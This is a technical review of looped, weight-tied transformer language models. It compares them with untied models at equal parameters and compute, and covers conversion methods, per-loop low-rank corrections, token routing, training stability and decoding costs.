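The evidence that looped language models reason better comes mainly from the primitives, which are narrow tasks. Saunshi and colleagues' four are all variants of looking up a variable, with at most one intermediate step, and the paper reports a single score per model.

Kapl and colleagues did not reproduce the gain on maths word problems. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 12⊗2 model scored 3.3%, far below the 13.6% of the 24-layer model and below even the untied 12-layer model, which used half the compute. Across both sizes, looped models beat untied models with the same number of parameters in three of six comparisons and lost the other three. At 360 million parameters, no model scored above 4.4%, so the comparisons at that size mean little. Kapl and colleagues list maths among the areas where looping helps most, but their scores don't support this.

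Schwethelm and colleagues ran the most careful test at equal compute, evaluating their language models on 18 tasks in four similar groups. They measured the loss on the correct answer, which is less erratic than accuracy in weak models. At their largest regular compute budget, they trained the best model of each design three times with different random seeds.

On factual questions, the untied model was best at every budget, and the looped models generally fell further behind as the loop count rose. On reading comprehension, two and four loops kept up with the untied model but eight didn't. On maths and the primitives, the differences between designs were no larger than the differences between seeds. The larger pair of models that they trained on 47 billion tokens gave this result, from a single run each:

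| Task group | Loss, untied | Loss, four loops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 2.123 | 2.204 | +0.081 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.980 | 1.030 | +0.050 |
| Maths word problems | 1.494 | 1.522 | +0.028 |
| Reasoning primitives | 0.802 | 0.797 | −0.005 |

The losses follow the order the theory predicts, with the largest on stored facts and none on the primitives. But the looped model only draws even on reasoning, whereas it got ahead in Saunshi and colleagues' experiment. Schwethelm and colleagues think their models are too small for the reasoning tasks, and they consider the link between a loop's value and reasoning untested at scale.

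Their results also complicate the claim that looping adds no knowledge. When they fitted φ, the exponent for the value of extra loops, to factual questions alone, they got 0.58, compared with 0.46 for validation loss. At 0.58, a block that runs four times is worth about 2.2 blocks on these questions. This need not conflict with the figure of 2 bits per parameter, because answering a question takes retrieval as well as storage, and extra loops may help with retrieval.

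Looping's clearest advantage is in combining stored facts that never appeared together in training, but the evidence for this comes from small models and invented facts. The variable-assignment tasks don't test this ability, because all the information is in the prompt. Testing it in ordinary language models would take a lot of compute. *Physics of Language Models* measured whether models can answer a question that needs two stored facts without writing down the intermediate one. Most stayed near random guessing. The ability began to appear only at 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, and even then it mostly vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Saunshi, Kapl, Schwethelm and their colleagues all compared much smaller language models.

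## Can a trained untied model be turned into a recursive one?

Most of the looped models so far started from random weights. But developers already have many well-trained untied models, and converting one would avoid paying for its training again. In *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024) introduced a conversion method that halves the number of stored layers and keeps much of the accuracy. They call the converted model a Recursive Transformer. They tested models of up to 2 billion parameters, and later work has used their method more than their reported scores.

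### Replacing many layers with a few

The conversion has three steps:

1. Choose a loop count that divides the number of layers. Gemma 2B, a Google model with 18 layers, can become nine layers that run twice or six that run three times.
2. Fill the shared block with weights from the original model.
3. Continue training on ordinary text, updating all the weights. Most of the comparisons used 15 billion tokens, about 0.5% of what Gemma saw in its original training.

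For the second step, Bae and colleagues compared three options. "Stepwise" copies layers at intervals through the original network, always including the first and the last. It is based on earlier evidence that language models still work fairly well when they skip a few layers. "Average" sets each shared matrix to the mean of the matrices it replaces. "Lower" copies only the first layers.

The table gives average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks for three models, each after 15 billion tokens of training in this experiment.

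| Model | Gemma 2B (%) | TinyLlama 1.1B (%) | Pythia 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, full size | 60.1 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Untied, half size, from random weights | 38.2 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| Looped twice, from random weights | 37.6 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
| Looped twice, Stepwise | 51.7 | 42.7 | 43.5 |
| Looped twice, Average | 46.7 | 42.2 | 43.3 |
| Looped twice, Lower | 47.1 | 38.3 | 43.6 |

Stepwise was the best option for Gemma and TinyLlama, and the three options were about equal for Pythia. The Stepwise versions lost 8.4, 3.7 and 5.3 points compared with the full-size models. Looping six Gemma layers three times lost more, scoring 47.8%.

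Bae and colleagues describe the converted TinyLlama as comparable to the original, but they compare it with the original before any further training, which scored 43.3%. After training on the same 15 billion extra tokens as the converted model, the original scored 46.4%.

### Most of the gain comes from the inherited weights

The converted models beat the half-size untied models by 7 to 14 points at the same parameter count, but this is weak evidence about the effect of looping. The half-size models started from random weights and were trained on only 15 billion tokens, while the converted Gemma started from weights that Google had trained on 3 trillion. The looped models that started from random weights did no better than the half-size ones.

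An experiment on a smaller model, Pythia 410M, separates the two effects. Not counting the token tables, all four versions below store 150 million parameters, half as many as the original. Each was trained on 15 billion tokens. The numbers are perplexities on the Pile, Pythia's original training data.

| | Random weights | Weights from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 14.11 | 11.48 |
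| Looped twice | 13.81 | 11.03 |

Inheriting the weights lowered the loss by 0.21 nats without any looping. Looping lowered it by 0.02 nats when starting from random weights and by 0.04 nats when starting from inherited ones. About five sixths of the total gain came from the inherited weights. The looped versions used twice the compute per token, so the remaining gain comes from extra depth and compute at a fixed parameter count.

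The same caution applies to the claim that the converted Gemma outperforms untied models of similar size. It scored 51.7%, beating Pythia 1B and a TinyLlama checkpoint trained on 105 billion tokens. However, Bae and colleagues also report that TinyLlama scored 53.1% after 3 trillion tokens, as many as Gemma was trained on. The two models were trained on different text, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but it gives no sign that a converted model beats a well-trained untied one of its size.

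Converting a model halves its memory but not its arithmetic, since it still runs 18 layers for every token. Conversion can make serving faster, though, because all the loops use the same weights. A server can process one user's first loop and another user's second loop in the same batch, and replace a finished request with a new one immediately. In a simulation, the converted Gemma produced about 1.9 times as many tokens per second as the original with ordinary batching. The simulation let each token stop as soon as its prediction matched the one from the last loop, but a real system wouldn't have that last prediction in advance.

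### A small correction for each loop

Strict tying forces one layer to do the work of several layers from different depths. Bae and colleagues' relaxed version gives each loop its own small correction to the shared weights. If W_ℓ is the original matrix at depth ℓ and W′ is the shared matrix that replaces it, then

$$W_\ell \approx W' + B_\ell A_\ell$$

For a d × d matrix, B_ℓ is d × r and A_ℓ is r × d, where r is the rank of the correction. This correction is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and developers mostly use it to fine-tune models with less memory and compute.

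B_ℓ and A_ℓ are initialized from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the difference W_ℓ − W′. The SVD writes this difference as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, and keeping the r largest gives the closest rank-r approximation. The model is strictly tied at rank zero and reproduces the original exactly at full rank. Training then updates the shared weights and the corrections together.

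Suppose six loops share a 1024 × 1024 matrix, and each loop has its own rank-16 correction. Each correction has 16 × (1024 + 1024) = 32,768 parameters.

| Design | Parameters stored for this matrix |
|---|---|
| Strict tying | 1.05 million |
| Strict tying plus six rank-16 corrections | 1.05 + 0.20 = 1.25 million |
| Six separate matrices | 6.29 million |

The corrections add 19% to the storage of the strictly tied matrix, and the total is still a fifth of the untied one. Their storage grows in proportion to their rank, and at a rank of about 427 the six corrections take as much storage as the five matrices that tying saved. With only two loops, the saving disappears when the rank reaches a quarter of the width. For Gemma, whose width is 2048, tying the square matrices therefore saves no storage at rank 512, and the remaining saving comes from the larger feed-forward matrices.

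The relaxed models start from the Average block, which worked best with corrections. When two loops share an average, their differences from it are the same matrix with opposite signs, each half the size of the gap between the original layers. Corrections to a Stepwise block were less useful. At rank 256, they lowered Gemma's accuracy from 51.7% to 47.8%, probably because a low-rank correction can't capture the difference between two unrelated layers.

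The table compares relaxed Gemma models with the best strictly tied one. The last two columns give the share of the removed parameters that the corrections restore and the share of the increase in loss (the log of perplexity) that they reverse.

| Gemma model | Parameters | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Parameters restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly tied, Stepwise | 0.99 billion | 12.85 | 51.7 | 0% | 0% |
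| Rank 64 | 1.07 billion | 12.83 | 52.1 | 8% | 1% |
| Rank 128 | 1.15 billion | 12.52 | 52.5 | 16% | 15% |
| Rank 256 | 1.30 billion | 12.10 | 54.2 | 31% | 34% |
| Rank 512 | 1.60 billion | 11.83 | 55.5 | 61% | 47% |
| Untied, full size | 1.99 billion | 10.76 | 60.1 | 100% | 100% |

Compared with the strictly tied Average model, which had a perplexity of 15.15, rank 64 recovers almost half of the loss by restoring 8% of the removed parameters. Choosing a better block recovers about as much without corrections, so much of this gain only makes up for a poor starting point. Compared with the better block, the loss recovered is roughly proportional to the parameters restored, except at the highest rank, where it is less. TinyLlama did better, with rank 64 recovering 21% of the loss by restoring 10% of the parameters.

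The corrections' starting values also matter. At rank 512, initializing them from the SVD gave 55.5%, compared with 49.0% when they started at zero. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping information from the original layers.

Bae and colleagues also trained for 60 billion tokens and added distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions of a larger one. The relaxed rank-512 Gemma then scored 58.4%, against 58.6% for the full-size model after the same number of extra tokens. The extra training had lowered the full-size model's score from 61.7%, probably because the new text was of lower quality than Google's. Bae and colleagues present their result as matching a model that trained on 3 trillion tokens, but it matches that model only after this drop. The relaxed model also stored 80% of the original's parameters.

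Corrections to attention lowered perplexity more per parameter than corrections to the feed-forward networks. Starting from rank 256 everywhere, halving the rank for the keys and values in attention saved about 10 million parameters and raised perplexity from 12.10 to 12.33. Halving it for the feed-forward networks saved about 120 million and raised perplexity to 12.56. This agrees with Jaggi's finding that sharing attention hurts more than sharing experts.

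### Different loop counts for different tokens

The earlier design ran every token through the same number of loops. Most of the same team changed that in *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trained looped models from scratch with a small router. The router scores the tokens after each loop and lets only the highest-scoring ones continue. With three loops, all tokens run the first, two thirds run the second and one third run the third. In one example, content words went through three loops and words like "and" went through two.

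They first compared ways of sharing layers and found that the loss was lowest when the first and last layers stayed untied and the middle layers looped as a block. They then trained these models on the same compute budget of 1.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Validation loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 315 million | 20 billion | 2.782 | 42.3 |
| Two loops for every token | 167 million | 20 billion | 2.808 | 42.6 |
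| Up to two loops, with routing | 167 million | 27 billion | 2.751 | 43.1 |
| Three loops for every token | 118 million | 20 billion | 2.847 | 41.5 |
| Up to three loops, with routing | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.793 | 42.6 |

Without routing, looping twice raised the loss by 0.026 nats, close to the smallest gap that Schwethelm and colleagues measured for two loops. With routing, the looped model beat the untied one despite having about half the parameters. Part of this gain came from using the saved compute to train on more text. But the routed model also beat the untied one when trained on the same 20 billion tokens, reaching a loss of 2.775 with 25% less compute.

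This is one of the better results for a looped model at equal training compute, but it doesn't show that tying helps, because untied models can also skip layers for easy tokens and the comparison doesn't include one that does. The advantage also depended on size. With three loops, the routed design lost to the untied one at the smallest scale (135 million parameters for the untied model) and matched or beat it at scales above 360 million.

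The router picks the highest-scoring tokens in a passage, which uses information about later tokens that a model doesn't have when it generates text. Bae, Kim and colleagues added a training loss that pushes the scores of chosen and rejected tokens far apart, so that the model can decide on each token without seeing the later ones.

### Training the corrections from the start

Other groups kept the fixed loop count and looked for better ways to let loops differ. In *Ouroboros* (2026), a small controller uses the current state to set the strength of each of a fixed set of corrections while the model runs. These corrections come from the SVD of the removed layers' differences. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) lists several more descendants, including a method that converts a standard trained model into a looped one with separate layers for reading the input and producing the output.

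In a converted model, the corrections can simply store information from the original layers. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) ruled out this explanation in *How to Loop Your Transformer* by training looped models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters from random weights, together with their corrections. In the main comparison, the whole stack of layers ran two, four or eight times, and each loop had rank-8 corrections to its attention and feed-forward weights.

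The corrections made little difference with two loops but clearly lowered the loss with four and eight. The loss fell on all six collections of text, though less consistently on program code. The version that most often worked best let each loop learn its own mixture of all the loops' corrections, but this mattered less than having corrections at all. The gains were smaller at 500 million and 1 billion parameters.

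The benefit also depended on the order of the layers. It was largest when the whole stack looped (A, B, A, B) and inconsistent when each layer repeated before the next one began (A, A, B, B). Ekbote and colleagues don't explain why, but one possibility is that the repeats of a layer receive similar inputs in the second order, so there is less reason for them to differ.

At 300 million parameters, the corrections added 1.1 to 4.3% to the parameter count, compared with 51.4% for doubling the number of untied layers. Doubling the layers doesn't double the count, presumably because the count includes a large output table. At similar training compute, the deeper untied model still had the lower loss. Ekbote and colleagues conclude that corrections make better use of parameters but not of compute. Other experiments found the same for looping itself.

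Models can also be partly tied, and these often do better than fully tied ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on group elements, a model with two distinct layers beat one with a single layer, and hyperconnections made each loop more useful while adding only 32 parameters. In language models, a small amount of untying recovers a useful part of what strict tying loses, especially when the block runs many times. It can't recover all of it, because a few million extra parameters can't store what several hundred million did.

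### Can tied loops do different work?

Loops with the same weights can carry out different computations, because each loop receives a different state and the block's attention layers and ReLU units respond to their input. The starting premise of *Ouroboros*, that such loops all perform the same operation, is therefore unjustified.

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this on walks through a graph in which every node points to one other node. The model receives the graph and a starting node and must name the node eight steps later. They trained a two-layer block, looped six or eight times, using only the final answer as feedback, and then decoded an answer after each loop. Within a single model, some walks advanced mostly one node per loop and others mostly two.

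They then froze a model that had six loops and added a seventh, with a small linear layer before it that changes each token's state separately. Such a layer can't look up connections in the graph, so any step along the path has to come from the frozen block. They trained one linear layer to make the block advance one node and another to make it advance two. On new graphs, the extra loop reached the next node 99.6% of the time with the first layer, compared with 48.2% with no added layer. With the second layer, it reached the node two steps ahead 98.2% of the time.

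The model chooses between the two steps largely through attention, which determines the tokens that each token reads from. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro, the looped language model, on a text version of the task. With a trained linear layer between loops, it answered 251 of 256 questions correctly. Without the layer, it answered none correctly, but when they copied in only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the run with the layer, it answered 248 correctly.

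So a tied block can hold more than one operation and select between them without loop-specific weights. This may be why separate corrections add so little with two loops. But taking one step along a path is similar to taking two, and the experiment doesn't show that a block can do entirely different jobs in different loops. Control also weakened with repetition. After three extra loops, each directed to take one step, only 56.3% of the answers were right. Wu and colleagues also found that the feedback a model received during training changed which steps the linear layer could produce, so the layer probably selects operations that the block has already learned.

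Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, looked for specialisation in two large looped models. A Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the state at one depth affects the state at a later depth, averaged over many texts. This gives a matrix that translates an early state into a later one, which researchers can use to read the words that the early state represents. Wang and Reid applied the lens to Ouro, which runs all of its 48 layers four times, and to Huginn, which loops a four-layer block (16 times in this study) between a short prelude and coda.

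Ouro behaved like one program run four times. Concepts formed in the middle layers of each loop and had to form again in the next. For a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the concept "Italy" was readable in both the second and third loops, but the lens could not trace it from one to the other. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which applies the loss after every loop, so each loop has to turn its state into a next-word prediction and the following loop has to convert it back. To change what Ouro was representing, they had to intervene in every remaining loop.

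Huginn looked more like a single deep network that reuses its weights. Concepts stayed at a steady level through all 16 loops, much as they persist through the middle layers of an untied transformer. But its loops were not specialised by depth, as untied layers can be. Lenses fitted to different loops had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so on average each loop had nearly the same effect on the state. This average can hide differences between inputs, such as the varying step sizes in the graph walks. Wang and Reid also found that Huginn keeps recomputing its concepts from the input, which it receives again at each loop, rather than simply storing them.

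The two models differ in block size, loop count, and training, so the comparison can't show which of these determines how a model uses its loops.

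## What have large looped language models shown?

Huginn and Ouro are much larger than the looped models in most of the controlled experiments, and their developers report that the two models match untied models with at least twice as many parameters. Better evidence of what looping adds comes from 2026, when several groups trained looped and untied models of similar size on the same text.

### Huginn and Ouro

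Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two prelude layers, a block of four layers that runs up to 32 times, and two coda layers. A token can pass through as many as 132 layers, although the model has weights for only eight. The state passed between loops starts as random noise, and the prelude's output is added back in at every loop. During training, the developers drew the number of loops at random from a broad distribution and backpropagated only through the last few.

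Because the loop count varied, Huginn had to learn to make usable predictions at many depths. Its scores rise over the early loops and then level off. In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) tested a version that stops looping once a token's state has almost stopped changing. This raised speed from 5.1 to 10.1 tokens per second. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, was 33.7%, compared with 33.2% for the full 32 loops, so about half of the compute did not improve accuracy on these problems.

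Ouro's developers trained it at two sizes, 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on several trillion tokens. It has no prelude or coda and runs its whole stack of layers four times. The training loss applies after every loop. Ouro's scores improve up to four loops, the number used in training, and slip beyond that. Yang, Han and colleagues found that this kind of overthinking is common in looped language models (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, 2026).

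Huginn's developers describe it as roughly comparable to OLMo-7B, an untied model with twice as many parameters. Ouro's developers report that their models match untied models with up to 12 billion parameters.

### Why a match with a larger model proves little

Models from different developers differ in their training text and training methods as well as in their architecture. Comparing Huginn with Ouro shows how much this can matter. Yu and colleagues ran both on the same tests, with these percentages of correct answers:

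| Model | Parameters | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | HumanEval (code) | StrategyQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 33.2 | 13.6 | 24.4 | 54.0 |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 78.7 | 50.2 | 69.5 | 64.0 |

Ouro scores far higher than Huginn with 40% of the parameters and an eighth of the loops, but not because of its design. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, trained models of both designs on the same text, with the same number of parameters and layer applications, and Huginn's design scored higher on all ten benchmarks. Their Huginn-style model reached 60.7% on GSM8K with 730 million parameters, almost twice the original Huginn's score. Even an untied model of that size, with no loops, reached 29.1%. The test prompts may differ between the two papers, but differences this large suggest that text and training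 matter more than the choice of loop. If Ouro matches another developer's 12-billion-parameter model, the reason could therefore be largely Ouro's training.

Looped models also use more compute than untied models with the same number of parameters. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that running Ouro's 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running an untied model with 10.4 billion parameters once. Ouro therefore saves memory but little or no compute when it matches an untied model of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

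One suggested size for an untied counterpart of Huginn is 112 billion parameters, 32 times Huginn's 3.5 billion. This is too high, because only four of Huginn's eight stored layers loop. Huginn applies 132 layers in total, 16.5 times the number it stores, so an untied counterpart would have about 58 billion parameters, still about eight times as many as OLMo-7B.

### The same text and the same arithmetic

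Huang and colleagues compared their looped models with untied ones trained on the same text. The looped model in the table below stores 28 layers, with eight in the prelude, twelve in a block that runs eight times, and eight in the coda, for an effective depth of 112. The untied models have 28 layers (the equal-parameter shallow baseline) or 112 layers (the equal-depth baseline), all of the same width.

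They then repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each layer stores 25 experts and uses two per token. The ordinary, or dense, models trained on 336 billion tokens and the MoE models on 500 billion. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Dense, untied, 28 layers | Dense, looped | Dense, untied, 112 layers | MoE, looped | MoE, untied, 112 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
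| Stored parameters | 0.73 billion | 0.73 billion | 2.9 billion | 8.0 billion | 32.0 billion |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 25.2 | 29.0 | 38.8 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.9 | 48.5 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.4 | 40.9 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 41.7 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 55.1 | 57.3 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 31.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 59.7 | 56.8 |
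| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 34.4 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 29.1 | 60.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 12.8 | 27.4 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 21.3 | 32.3 | 42.1 | 49.4 | 56.1 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 35.2 | 45.2 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Average | 30.7 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 59.8 | 61.6 |

Among the dense models, the looped one beats the untied model with the same number of parameters on every benchmark, but uses four times the compute. It loses on every benchmark to the untied model of the same depth, which has four times as many parameters.

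How much looping helps depends on the task, as it did in smaller models. On GSM8K, the looped model closes 90% of the gap between the two untied models, and on DROP, where the passage contains the answer, it closes 97%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it closes only 28%. It closes only 42% on MATH-500, even though that benchmark tests reasoning.

Looping's best result at this scale comes from the MoE models. The looped model does the same amount of arithmetic as the untied one with a quarter of the parameters, and scores only 1.9 points lower on average. It scores higher on GSM8K and DROP, and both models solve 267 of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Its largest loss is again on TriviaQA, at 8 points.

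Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to the experts. Looped MoE models can choose different experts in each loop, so the loops don't have to use the same weights. When they forced loops two to eight to use the experts chosen in the first loop, accuracy fell on all six tasks they tested.

Limited training may also have narrowed the looped model's deficit on factual questions. The untied MoE model saw about 16 tokens per stored parameter, compared with about 116 for the dense 112-layer model, so it had less opportunity to fill its parameters with facts.

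The 112-layer baseline may also be weaker than the best untied model with the same parameter count and compute, since very deep, narrow untied networks can perform badly. A dense 28-layer model of twice the width would fit the same budget. Huang and colleagues trained each design with a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Which layers loop matters too. Looping the middle twelve of 28 layers eight times gives the same depth and parameter count as looping all 28 four times, but it raised MATH-500 from 20.8% to 32.8% and GSM8K from 55.0% to 62.0%. TriviaQA barely changed. Feeding the prelude's output back in at each loop then added 6.6 points on BBH and about 5 on code, but lowered maths by about 3. Starting the loop from random noise, as Huginn does, gave no consistent benefit.

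### Two loops against a standard model

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a looped design called U-MoLT with OLMo3, an untied architecture. U-MoLT loops only the first half of its layers, and the second half uses the result to predict the next token. All the models were trained on 400 billion tokens. Accuracy is averaged over ten benchmarks, and perplexity over ten collections of text.

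| Model size | Accuracy, untied (%) | Accuracy, looped (%) | Perplexity, untied | Perplexity, looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million, dense | 56.6 | 59.1 | 15.64 | 14.86 |
| 1.5 billion, dense | 61.2 | 62.6 | 13.86 | 13.15 |
| 3 billion, MoE | 60.1 | 62.2 | 13.99 | 13.24 |

The looped model is better than the untied model at every size, with almost the same number of parameters and the same training text. But it takes about twice as much compute to train, because the training loss applies to both loops and each loop needs a pass through all the layers. In models with 113 million parameters, a training step took 965 milliseconds for a version of U-MoLT and 494 for the untied model.

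Zhu and colleagues report that, at 700 million parameters, U-MoLT reaches the untied model's final loss after 233 billion tokens instead of 400 billion, making it 1.7 times as token-efficient. But it uses twice the compute per token, so it needs about 16% more compute to reach that loss. In the table, the untied model with 1.5 billion parameters takes about as much compute to train as the looped one with 700 million, and has better accuracy and perplexity. Looping improved accuracy a little over half as much as doubling the model's size did, and perplexity a little under half as much.

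U-MoLT also differs from OLMo3 in ways that don't require looping, such as letting layers use what earlier layers computed for the same token. In the 113-million-parameter models, looping an ordinary transformer twice lowered the loss by 0.019, while the version of U-MoLT closest to the standard design lowered it by 0.039. The comparison doesn't include an untied model with the same extra connections, so looping may account for only part of the gains in the table.

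The same team adapted a pretrained untied model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, into a looped one and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. The looped version reached an average loss of 2.480, compared with 2.496 for the original architecture with the same extra training. It had only 0.4% more parameters but again used more compute.

### Matching training time instead of arithmetic

*Loop the Loopies!* compares Loopie, a looped MoE model with 20 billion parameters (2 billion active per token), with an untied model that has 30 billion parameters (3 billion active). Loopie has 27 layers and runs each one twice before moving on to the next, while the untied model has 48 layers. Gao and colleagues chose Loopie's size so that a training step took about as long for both models.

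Loopie was behind the untied model early in training, passed it after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the run ended at 800 billion. Four smaller pairs of models, with up to 1 billion active parameters in the untied model, gave the same result. The looped models therefore did better than the untied ones with a third fewer parameters and the same training time.

However, Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in its layers as the other model. It did this in the same time because it stores fewer layers, which reduces the memory that training needs for intermediate results. Each processor could then work on two sequences at once instead of one, which used the hardware more efficiently.

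Looping may not be necessary for this gain. Memory for intermediate results grows with the number of stored layers times their width. An untied model with 24 layers, each 1.41 times as wide, would do the same amount of arithmetic as the 48-layer model with about 71% of its memory. Loopie needs about 63%. Gao and colleagues' comparison does not include such a wide, shallow untied model.

### Why training gets harder with more loops

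Most of the looped models from these runs use few loops. Gao and colleagues chose two because the benefit of each further loop over storing more layers fell quickly. But long loops are also difficult to train.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, looped a six-layer transformer six, nine and twelve times. The training loss was higher with nine loops than with six for most of the first 2,000 steps. With twelve, the loss soon stopped improving and the state kept growing. Prairie and colleagues saw similar instability in earlier looped designs.

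*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. A training step changes every layer at once, so in a deep network the combined change in the output can be too large. DeepNorm, a standard remedy for untied networks, makes each layer's contribution smaller as depth grows. It multiplies the old state by a factor α before adding a layer's output, and scales some of the initial weights by a factor β.

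A network with N layers has 2N sublayers, counting attention and feed-forward separately. One training step changes the output by roughly (β/α)² per sublayer, for a total of

$$2N\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

DeepNorm sets β/α to 1/(2√N), so the total is ½ at any depth.

Sharing weights changes this calculation because the update to a shared weight sums the gradients from all R loops, and every loop then uses the updated weight. If those gradients point in the same direction, the combined effect is proportional to R², compared with R for R separate weights. The total therefore grows by a factor of R, from ½ to R/2, which is 2 for four loops and 16 for 32 loops.

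DeepLoop sets β/α to 1/(4N) instead. If the model stores K layers, then N = KR and the total is

$$2N \cdot R \cdot \frac{1}{16N^2} = \frac{R}{8N} = \frac{1}{8K}$$

which doesn't depend on the number of loops. In language models the size of GPT-2 small and medium, the new rule made little difference without looping and lowered the validation loss at every loop count above one. The calculation covers the worst case, in which all the gradients agree. If gradients from different loops are unrelated, the ordinary DeepNorm rule is enough. Li and Zhang's team tested the rule only on small models, so it remains to be seen how well it works at the scale of Huginn or Ouro.

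### Fixed points

Extra loops help only if they keep improving the state. Huginn's state tends towards a fixed point, so later loops change little. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* measured how small disturbances grow or shrink over the loops. In Huginn, disturbances shrank in every direction, while Ouro-1.4B was mildly chaotic and did not converge.

Both behaviours limit the useful number of loops. A model that converges gains little from running longer, and one that doesn't converge can drift away from a good answer. Yang, Han and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and effectiveness. Predictions for individual tokens can also get worse before the model's overall performance does. Yu and colleagues found that for roughly 10 to 15% of the tokens in Huginn's reasoning, the model became confident too early and later tried to revise its prediction.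 Many of these tokens were numbers, arithmetic operators or words that begin a new step.

The training method affects whether a looped model's state converges. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64 loops. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when training had backpropagated through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated through only the last two. When backpropagation covers only the last two loops, the earlier loops receive no direct gradient, so the model learns to improve whatever state it is given, which helps the state converge.

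### Slower decoding and larger caches

A looped model generates text more slowly than an untied model with the same number of stored layers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with models of 113 million parameters. An untied model took 1.00 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt and run 64 generation steps, while the same model looped twice took 1.97 seconds.

The cache also grows with the loop count. At 32 loops, Huginn needs 132 entries per token, compared with eight for an untied model with the same number of stored layers.

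One remedy is to keep only the cache entries from the last loop and use them in every loop of later tokens. This should work if the state has converged, because the entries from the last few loops are then nearly the same. It barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's falls sharply. The Part II experiments show the same contrast in models with 1.6 billion parameters. In a model trained with a fixed loop count, sharing the cache lowered the GSM8K score from 50.6% to 21.2%. In a model trained with a varied loop count that the training process adjusted, sharing cut the cache to a third of its size and changed average benchmark scores by at most 0.4 points.

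Huang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the state the loops would reach when reading the prompt. It processed 8,000-token prompts up to 1.79 times faster than the looped model, with average scores 1.0 to 4.5 points lower. A single pass through a separate network can therefore replace much of the looping on prompts, although that network needs extra parameters.

U-MoLT avoids most of the extra generation time by changing what passes between loops. In an ordinary looped model, a token's second loop depends on the output of its first, so the loops must run in order. In U-MoLT, each loop starts again from the original token and uses what earlier tokens produced in the previous loop. Those earlier results are stored, so a new token can go through the layers once. The 113-million-parameter version took 1.00 seconds on the speed test, the same as the untied model, and had almost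 the same loss as the version that ran both loops.

During generation, U-MoLT repeats its computation from one token to the next, much as a recurrent network does, instead of running several loops on each token. Training still requires both loops, so faster generation doesn't change the comparison at equal training compute.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is the most prominent model that may loop its layers. The Information and Fortune reported that it uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist said that its computation depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, it could run a stack as deep as GPT-4's at most about twice, but it could loop a shorter block more times.

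OpenAI has not published an untied counterpart to GPT-6 Astra trained on the same data with the same compute, so Astra's benchmark scores can't show how much of its ability comes from looping.
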